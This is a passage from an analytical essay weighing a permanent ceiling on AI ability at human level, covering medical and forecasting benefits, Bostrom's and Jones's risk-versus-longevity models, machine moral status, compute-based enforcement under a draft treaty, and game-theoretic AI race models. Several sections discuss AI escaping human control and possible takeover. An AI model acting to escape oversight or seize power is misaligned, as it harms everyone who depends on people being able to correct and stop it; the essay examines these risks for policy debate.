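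The simulations assume that intelligence only helps an agent choose from a given list, and that every test takes the same time for everyone. A brilliant scientist may think of something that isn't on the list, or design one experiment that replaces ten. Luuk presents the model as an illustration and acknowledges that lowering intelligence slowed progress in every scenario. He replies that if AI improves quickly, nobody will be able to reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, there will be time for limits on control and knowledge to work. This argument doesn't rule out a ceiling set in advance. His better point is that a ceiling on intelligence wouldn't limit control or knowledge, so a system with low intelligence would still be dangerous if it had a weapon recipe and access to a laboratory.

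He proposes that developers keep dangerous knowledge out of training data and require several people to approve critical actions. He admits these measures are weakest where everything is digital and a system can act in seconds, and recommends physical keys there.

| Concern | A line that follows it closely | What a ceiling at parity would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Limits on hacking ability and network access | A less capable system that hacks well |
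| Weapons | Limits on dangerous knowledge | A less capable system with a recipe |
| AI that rapidly improves AI | Limits on automated AI research | A system that is good at research and poor at much else |
| Domination | Limits on what machines control | Mediocre machines that nobody can overrule |
| Loss of first place | A ceiling at parity | Nothing that matters to this concern |

Limits on automated AI research deserve special consideration, because a system that could design much better successors might lead to AI that exceeds every other limit. It could do this without being able to teach a class or write a novel, so the point at which it became dangerous might not be close to human-level ability overall.

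Specific limits have two weaknesses. Somebody has to predict which abilities will be dangerous, and such predictions can be wrong. Weizenbaum, for example, chose speech recognition. Abilities also tend to develop together. A model that is good at finding software flaws for engineers to fix is also good at finding flaws to exploit, and a developer may be unable to remove one skill without the other. If this is true of dangerous abilities in general, governments may have to limit general ability after all, and they would set the limit where those abilities appear, which for hacking was below human parity.

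## What people, and perhaps machines, would lose

Any government that limited AI's general ability would give up some of the good that more capable machines could have done. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because some of the most useful AI so far does only one job, but does it very well, and most versions of the limit would still allow such systems.

### Benefits that would survive

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the full results of a randomised trial in which AI sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had screening with AI and 52,872 had the usual screening.

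Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. False alarms were equally rare, with 98.5% of women without cancer getting the all-clear in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors.

In a mammography trial of more than 100,000 women, fewer of those screened with AI had interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, or about 82 women against 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of 11 women in a trial this large could easily be chance. The researchers aimed only to show that screening with AI was no worse. The saving in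 labour is more certain. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that used to take about a decade. An extra day gives cities more time to decide whether to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center found that hurricane forecasts were exceptionally good throughout the 2025 season, and The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* credits DeepMind's AI with a key part in this.

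Neither the mammography system nor the hurricane model can do the other's job, so a limit on general ability would allow both. Aguirre's plan would too, because it permits highly capable tools. The strict rule, under which no machine may beat people at any task on a list, could ban them, but legislators could leave medicine and weather off the list.

### Benefits it would forbid

An AI that could do general research would be harder to exempt. To cure a disease, someone may have to notice an odd result in one field, connect it with another, design an experiment and persuade a hospital to run it. A machine that did all of this better than people would exceed human-level ability by almost any definition.

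Amodei has made the best-known prediction of what such machines could do. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He predicted they would prevent or cure nearly all infectious diseases, most cancers and Alzheimer's disease, and that people might live to about 150. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the essay inspired but fears that Amodei might launch such a system without asking anyone's permission.

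Amodei, an AI developer, made this forecast about machines that did not yet exist. He trained as a biophysicist and knows the obstacles better than most executives do, but his company benefits when people believe him.

Drug trial results would be a good test of Amodei's predictions. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, and that share should fall sharply if AI comes to understand disease as well as he expects. New treatments should also arrive much faster. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, four to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instant but testing took as long as before, the drug would arrive after eight years, only 1.5 times as fast. Fitting a century of progress into a decade means going ten times as fast, so AI would have to shorten the trials too, or find many good drugs at once. Amodei expects drugs so effective that shorter trials can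 prove they work. AI's success in mathematics is poor evidence for this, because mathematicians can check a proof without running a trial that lasts years.

The most important question about the ceiling is whether specialised tools could do nearly as well as general machines. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins and can do little else, yet it won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If scientists with many such tools could cure most diseases, patients would lose little under the ceiling.

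A ceiling would also allow any number of AI researchers just below human level. A hundred thousand AI biologists might find plenty of drugs, though perhaps not the idea that everyone had missed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that systems just short of general AI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people around the world. But those delays would also slow down a superhuman researcher. And if the AI biologists did succeed, they would put human biologists out of work, which is one of the harms the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

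### A break-even calculation

Nobody knows how much longer people would live with superintelligence, but a simple calculation shows how the answer would affect the choice. Suppose that people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 60 with it, and that building it has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. The gamble lengthens their lives on average only if

(1 − *p*) × 60 > 40

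This holds when *p* is below one third. At a risk of 20%, people could expect 48 years and would gain eight. At 40% they could expect 36 and would lose four.

Bostrom uses these figures for a modest case in which superintelligence doesn't stop ageing. In his main case, it keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007), and the break-even risk would be 97.1%.

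Life with superintelligence might also be better or worse. If each year of it were worth *q* ordinary years, the break-even risk in the modest case would be

1 − 40/(60*q*)

Bostrom tabulates the break-even risk for lives that are equally good, twice as good and ten times as good, and gets 66.7% and 93.3% for the last two. Someone who agrees with Sparrow that people would be pets would choose a *q* below 1. The break-even risk falls to about 17% at 0.8 and to zero at two thirds. A person who thought life as a pet was only half as good should therefore turn down the extra 20 years even if the laboratory had proved the machine safe.

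If people were offered 1,400 years of life as pets, refusing would make sense only if they valued each of those years at less than a thirty-fifth of an ordinary year. Few people would value life under the kindest imaginable master so little. They could still refuse if they thought freedom should not be traded for years of life, but they would also be refusing for other people, including some who would gladly accept.

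The laboratory's proof makes *p* zero, so in the modest case each person would lose 20 years of life under a permanent ceiling, or 160 billion years in total for eight billion people. A defender of the ceiling has to show that something else is worth that much, or that people could get most of those years another way.

### Wealth and longer lives

Longer lives matter much more than greater wealth in the models of Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to choose when to switch it off.

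He starts from the usual American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person spends in a year. The 10% gain from another year of AI is ten times the 1% risk, so the gain is worth the risk as long as that multiple is below ten. The multiple rises as people get richer and have more to lose, and society should stop when it reaches ten.

The stopping date depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone died. If extra money loses value faster, so that well-being approaches an upper limit, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of gain to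 risk is only five, and society should never start. Jones admits that the two risk figures are "completely made up", so the results show what the answer depends on but are not a guide to what to do.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | If extra money loses value slowly | If it loses value quickly |
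|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35.0% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93.4% | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% |

Jones finds the first column unappealing because, under it, people would risk near-certain extinction for money. Economists more often make assumptions like those behind the second column, where unlimited wealth is hardly better than fast growth because people who are already comfortable have little left to buy. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in his model from 100 years to 200, makes a much bigger difference. Jones points out that poor people would have more reason to gamble for wealth because extra money would do more for them.

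The percentages also measure how much people would lose under a ceiling if the machine were safe. An acceptable risk of 30.4% means that people without the machine would miss out on 30.4% of the well-being they would have had with it. But if specialised AI, which the ceiling allows, had already halved the death rate, even unlimited wealth would add only about 6% by Jones's formula. Most of the loss may therefore depend on whether people can extend their lives without general machines.

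### How long to wait

Bostrom then asks how long to wait, rather than only comparing now with never. Every year of delay lets researchers make the machine safer, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. He compares humanity to a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or hope for a better surgeon later.

He calls the initial risk of catastrophe *p*₀ and the rate at which research reduces it *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If every year of life counts equally, the best time to launch is

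*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the best wait comes out negative, people should launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best wait is then 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so the delay would also reduce the average person's chance of survival by about two points.

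The next table shows the best wait for three starting risks, assuming the same rate of safety progress. Each row adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
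| Life becomes twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

A permanent ban is the best choice only when the risk is high and research does nothing to reduce it. Even very slow safety progress makes delay better than a permanent ban, though with the 3% discount the wait can be nearly 800 years. These results favour a conditional prohibition over a permanent ceiling.

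Bostrom also thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had a finished system to study. He therefore favours building general AI quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ceiling at human parity would prevent this safety research because nobody could build the system. He also worries that a pause might become a permanent ban that nobody had chosen, and he stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

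Bostrom's assumption about medical progress matters a great deal for the ceiling, because fewer people would die during the wait if medicine improved without superintelligence. He gives the example of people who learn that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might reasonably wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. This fits the result from Jones's formula, and it gives supporters of a long ban a reason to spend heavily on specialised medical AI.

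### Delay and permanent loss

Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical waste* that a civilisation with very advanced technology could settle other star systems and support vast numbers of happy people, so every year of delay loses some of those lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should aim for safety rather than speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only a tiny share of them, since stars last for billions of years.

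Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A century's delay would lose a ten-millionth of that time, while one extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce the expected total by a hundredth. Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

His two papers differ mainly in whose lives he counts. In the 2026 paper he considers only people who already exist, and delay would do them great harm. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 39% of them would die during a twenty-year wait. In 2003 he was mostly counting everyone who might ever live, and a twenty-year wait hardly affects that total.

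Under a permanent ceiling, people alive now would lose whatever extra years superintelligence could have given them. If humanity needs superhuman machines to spread beyond the Earth, later generations would lose almost everything Bostrom hoped for, much as they would if humanity died out. In a 2013 paper, he classed both permanent stagnation and extinction as existential catastrophes, events that would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

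A ceiling on AI ability might not cause that loss. Millions of human-level machines might still be able to design and build starships, only more slowly, and on this view delay matters little. Even a ceiling that a later generation repealed after 10,000 years would count as a short delay. The 2003 argument is therefore strong against a ban that nobody can ever lift but weak against a very long one. It also has no force for people who think that never being born harms nobody.

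### Whether to add up lives at all

Häggström objects to the whole approach because it counts years of well-being and ignores most of what people want. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He also finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent. His earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), describes an imaginary taxi driver who at least asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

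Häggström adds that small risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI. If companies took a 2% risk with every new model, humanity would have only a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases. This is a serious objection to treating Bostrom's percentages as permission to take such risks, but the laboratory's machine carries no such risk.

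Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised objections that would apply even to a safe machine. One wrote that people want happy children and a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years includes neither. Bostrom replied that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, and that most people already live among devices they don't understand. His reply is partly fair, but people who don't understand their phones can usually find someone who does.

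Another reader argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's survival for a tiny chance of immortality. That is a good reason for existing people to consider future generations too when extinction is possible. But it doesn't support keeping AI below human level once more capable AI is safe, since later generations would presumably also want cures for their diseases.

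People who refuse to add up welfare may seem likely to support the ceiling. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares complaints one person at a time. In his example, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station is getting painful shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon would free him at once, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's.

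This method weakens some arguments for the ceiling. A woman of 55 with early Alzheimer's disease could complain that the law forbade the research that would have saved her mind. A man who dislikes belonging to the second most intelligent kind of being has a much weaker complaint, even if billions of people share it. To match hers, the harm would have to be severe for each person. Being ruled by a machine that nobody could remove from power might be that severe, but it would justify banning only machines that people can't stop.

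### Who would get the extra years

The break-even example also assumes that everyone would get the extra 20 years. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might gain much more than others, but he sets the question aside. Suppose that only one person in ten got the extra years while everyone shared the risk. The average with superintelligence would then be 42 years instead of 60, and the break-even risk would fall from 33% to just under 5%. Nine people in ten should refuse even that lower risk, because they would get nothing for it.

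Unequal access weakens another of Bostrom's arguments. He points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and the least time to wait, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. His argument holds only if the treatments reach these people. Drug combinations began to cut AIDS deaths sharply in rich countries in 1996, but several years later most African patients who needed the drugs still weren't getting them.

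But the history of those drugs is a poor argument for a ceiling. Cheap generic versions and foreign aid eventually brought them to millions of people in Africa, and hardly anyone now wishes that chemists had never found them. A ceiling would stop the rich from getting a cure first by stopping everyone from getting it. A ceiling would be easier to defend if the machine made poor people worse off, for instance by taking away their work and political influence. Governments could then prohibit the machine until its owners agreed to share the gains.

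### Whether a limited machine would have a complaint

Bostrom also sets aside the interests of machines, which could matter a great deal if machines can have moral status. A machine whose designers kept it less able than it could have been might have grounds for complaint, unlike a superhuman machine that nobody ever builds.

The philosopher Paul Thompson discussed a similar puzzle about animals in a 2008 paper on what he called the blind chicken problem. Hens on crowded farms peck and injure one another, and a strain of chickens born blind seems to suffer less from the crowding. Switching to this strain might reduce suffering, and no hen would lose her sight, because the hens would be born blind. Yet the idea repels most people, and Thompson found that the standard theories of animal welfare and animal rights have trouble explaining why.

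One explanation is that the farmer changes the victim when he ought to change the farm. This would apply to a company that removed a machine's ability to mind its working conditions. It applies less clearly to the ceiling, which would limit machines for people's sake and wouldn't necessarily make the machines' lives better or worse.

A limited machine also differs from a blind hen in that machines have no normal level of ability to fall short of. Hens normally see, so a blind one lacks something that belongs to her kind. A machine held just below human parity would have roughly the abilities of a person, and hardly anyone thinks parents wrong ordinary children by not making them geniuses. If a human mind is good enough for a human being to live well, it is hard to see why having a similar one would injure a machine.

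### The non-identity problem

A machine far below the human level might have a stronger complaint, but it would run into the non-identity problem. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a girl of 14 who decides to have a child, though she could give a child a better start if she waited. But if she waited, she would have a different child, so the one she has now can't say that waiting would have been better for him. He would never have existed. Many people still think she had a reason to wait. Parfit suggested that when the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have worse lives than those who would have existed instead.

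Engineers could say the same about a limited machine. Had they built a cleverer one, it would have been a different machine, and this one would not exist. Whether that excuse works depends on how they limit it:

- *They train a smaller model from the start.* The larger model would probably have been a different individual, so the small one has no better life of its own to point to.
- *They train a very capable model and then remove some of its abilities.* The machine may have existed before the change, in which case it could have lost something.
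- *They leave the model alone but give it less time to think.* This is the same machine under a restriction, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise.

If machines might have moral status, it would be better to stop developers before they train an overly capable model than to weaken or destroy it afterwards. Sanders and Casar's bill requires the destruction of an illegal superintelligence. That would be no worse than scrapping a car if the machine had no interests, but if it did, the government might be killing someone for its makers' crime.

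Giving a being a good life overall doesn't excuse everything done to it either. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a couple who have a son only on the understanding that they may painlessly kill him when he is nine. He has nine happy years and would not have existed otherwise, but killing him is still monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that the makers of a machine with human-like interests can't defend mistreating it by saying that it owes them its existence. They think its makers would owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children.

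Schwitzgebel and Garza returned to the design of AI in a 2020 chapter, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. In one of their examples, engineers build a conscious space probe that wants to die gathering data near the Sun. It goes happily, but they think its makers have wronged it by giving it too low an opinion of its own worth. They hold that any AI with interests as weighty as a person's should be able to appreciate its own value and think about its own values. This doesn't require great ability at physics or medicine, so developers could meet the requirement under a ceiling on ability, as long as they didn't stay under it by making the AI unable to question how people treated it.

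They also propose that developers avoid building machines whose moral status is unclear. People might sacrifice real human interests for a machine that isn't a person, or do terrible wrongs to one that is by treating it as a tool. This policy would limit AI, but not specifically at human-level ability, since the moral status of a machine with quite modest ability could also be unclear.

### Suffering at low ability

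A ceiling on AI ability would not prevent machines from suffering, because suffering doesn't require much intelligence. Mice are far less intelligent than humans, but most people who have seen one in a trap believe that it feels pain. Until the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they thought a baby's brain was too immature to feel much. A being that can't describe its pain is easy to ignore, so people might be slower to notice suffering in a simple machine than in a more capable one.

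Very capable machines might equally feel nothing. The mammography system does its job without any sign of an inner life, and the same could be true of a program that outperformed people at everything. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has feelings. A system's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from text in which people describe their own.

A cap at human-level ability would still allow a company to build a machine with the mind of a frightened mouse and run 100,000 copies of it, so someone who wanted to prevent artificial suffering would need a different rule. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at, or knowingly risks, creating machine consciousness. His proposal is hard to apply while scientists disagree about what consciousness requires, but it at least addresses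 consciousness rather than how clever the machine is.

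## Whether a ceiling could be enforced

A government that accepted these losses would still have to stop developers from training a machine above the ceiling. It would need to act before training, because people can copy or steal a finished model. But inspectors can't test a model before it exists, and developers are often surprised by what their own models can do. Regulators would therefore have to limit something that they can measure in advance and that usually rises with ability.

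### What inspectors can count

Proposals usually set the ceiling on training compute, because developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more computing power. Aguirre explains that hardware is easier to control than software because anyone can copy a program for almost nothing and send it across a border, while the chips that train advanced AI are scarce, expensive and hard to make. He compares these chips to enriched uranium, and thinks they could be easier to manage than uranium because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could work only in approved places, connect only to approved chips, or stop unless a regulator kept renewing its licence.

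Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC uses machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and the American firm NVIDIA designs most of the chips. The data centres that train powerful AI use as much electricity as small cities and are visible in satellite photographs.

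Training compute is a crude measure of ability. No specific amount corresponds to human level, and the same amount could produce a superhuman Go program or a mediocre general assistant. Better training methods also reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. A cautious regulator would have to set the limit low, which would ban some models well below human level.

### A draft agreement, step by step

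Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed plan for such a limit. Their plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability far above human level. But nobody knows how close developers could safely come to it, so the plan would halt progress before anyone built human-level systems that could automate AI research.

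Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries, with a technical body running the inspections. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
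| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Unlike perplexity, these limits count reinforcement learning, though not the time a finished model spends reasoning before it answers.

Countries would then have 120 days to move their AI chips into declared sites and register them. The rule would apply to any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which are widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a group small enough to escape registration would take a long time.

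At the same speed per chip, a larger hidden group of 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Miotti's satellites would therefore find the giant data centres but might miss a site big enough to break the draft's limit. One such run would be far smaller than those used to train the leading models, so it would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence. To find smaller sites, the coalition would track new chips from the factory, search sales records and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

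At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and power meters, and could rerun some of the work to check that operators had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, which can support running a finished model but make it hard to train a new one. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues focused on training because finished models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. AI is now helping to build its successors, so inspectors might also have to check what finished models are being used for. Scher and colleagues expect such checks to require more invasive measures.

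The draft would also restrict research, since better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the compute limit. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways to train general AI, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this practical.

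A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection, and the suspect would have 24 hours to open the site. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory and leave the other to rely on its spies.

Violators would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb their equipment, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. These threats might stop a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

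Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement, people would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments would also gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues add that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

The draft's restrictions are meant to last until researchers have a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades from now, so the plan is a conditional prohibition. A permanent ceiling could use the same inspectors, but it would need them forever. It would also need a rule about copies of existing models, because the draft lets companies keep running them on monitored chips.

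### Models that already exist

Some models available when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft already exceeded its main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. A ceiling at human parity could also rule out existing systems. AI already outperforms people in mathematics, so a strict rule would require companies to withdraw the systems that do so.

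A company can withdraw a model quickly if the model runs only on computers the company controls. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because the government feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disagreed with the order but complied, which meant cutting off everyone, even though hundreds of millions of people had access. It restored Fable on 1 July with extra safeguards.

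Restoring it was possible because Anthropic still had the model. A permanent ceiling would require the company to destroy the model or weaken it for good. Inspectors would have trouble confirming this because, although they can watch someone crush a chip, they can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of a file.

Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download them and run the model without the company's help. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall these files, so they would let people use them and ban only large amounts of further training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about five times the draft's limit to train but can run on a single H100 chip, so a search for large groups of chips would never find everyone using it.

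People normally abandon old models when better ones appear. If a ceiling banned the better ones, the published models would remain among the best available, and people would have a good reason to keep copies.

A defender of the ceiling could answer that a law needn't stop every hobbyist. A bank that replaced its staff with AI, or a ministry that let AI decide benefit claims, would need many chips and leave records that inspectors could check. Prison terms like those in Sanders and Casar's bill would also discourage managers from using a banned model openly. Such enforcement could protect jobs and self-government fairly well. But it regulates how institutions use AI, which governments could do without capping its ability.

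### Whether countries would want to join

The usual objection to an international limit is that each country would want the others to stop while it carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues including Aguirre, uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest.

Their model has two countries, one of which may be ahead. Each chooses to pause, which they treat as completely safe, or to race. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% risk that it loses control of its AI. The choice depends on four quantities:

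- Δ is the leader's advantage in ability to build superintelligence.
- σ is the uncertainty about how to build it, or whether anyone can.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, compared with a safe win worth 1. Both countries pay it, whichever one caused the disaster.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

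*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the countries are otherwise equal, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%.

Suppose a safe win is worth 100 points, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe takes away C points. A country that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × C) points. That is 57 points if C is 100, but only 20 if C is 400. The other results follow in the same way.

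| What the countries do | If catastrophe costs 100 | If catastrophe costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one races | 57 for the racer, 6 for the other | 20 for the racer, −31 for the other |
| Both race | 27.5 each | −17.5 each |

When a catastrophe is scored as a loss of 100 points, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then get 27.5 points, though they would have got 50 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause is worth little because each side gains by breaking it.

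When the harm from catastrophe is set at 400, a country that expects the other to pause does better by pausing too, with a payoff of 50 instead of 20. If it expects the other to race, it does better by racing, with a payoff of −17.5 instead of −31. Both countries would prefer that they both pause, but neither wants to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust".

Inspections help because they give each side a reason to expect the other to pause. If losing control of AI counts as a loss of 400, a country should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will. If the loss is 200, it would need to be about 79% sure. The more both governments fear losing control, the less reliable the inspections have to be.

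For equal countries under these assumptions, racing is always better when the loss from catastrophe is below about 159 points, and pausing is always better when it is above about 886. A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, a mutual pause becomes stable at about 81 points. Doubling σ has a similar effect, lowering the threshold for a stable pause to about 76 points, because a country that sprints is less sure of winning.

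A large lead can make agreement harder. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 300. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind should still race, since racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It might pause if the leader offered to share the benefits, which would reduce *W*.

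The conclusions depend heavily on numbers nobody knows. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk themselves, based on surveys of AI researchers. As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These show growing concern but are little guide to how much power a government would give up, and Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for a moratorium still looks limited.

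They also acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. It has only two countries, which choose once and have no option to continue more carefully. Both know who is ahead and how bad a catastrophe would be. Real governments may disagree about these things, and leaders who face an election may care more about the next two years than about their country's long-term interests. The loser in the model also stops trying, though a real country might build its own superintelligence later.

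The table's biggest limitation for judging a permanent ceiling is its assumption that someone still wins after a mutual pause. The 50 points represent each country's even chance of building superintelligence safely. Under a permanent ceiling nobody would ever build it, so the value of mutual restraint would depend on how much countries valued life without it. If they found the winner's prize more attractive than that life, restraint would be harder to maintain than the table suggests.

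Countries in the model pause because they fear losing control. Once the laboratory proves to everyone that the machine is safe, that reason for restraint disappears. A government might still refuse to build it for the sake of dignity or self-government, but other governments would gain by building it and might not share those values.

### Amodei and Miotti

Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that building it takes little more than data and computing power, and he saw no meaningful way to make those states stop. He also wanted governments to start with limited rules and adopt stronger ones only if they had stronger evidence of danger.

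Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international ban now, arguing that the AI industry is so large that cheating would be visible and that countries could respond to violators with export controls and sanctions. On this view, no country gains from a machine that could overpower every government, including its own. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the same point in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home before building a coalition.

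Amodei and Miotti disagree mainly about how likely we are to lose control of AI and how bad that would be. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, so he worries about who gets powerful AI first. Miotti thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so he sees no value in getting it first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, Amodei's beliefs favour continuing to build and Miotti's favour a pause, even if they agree about everything else.

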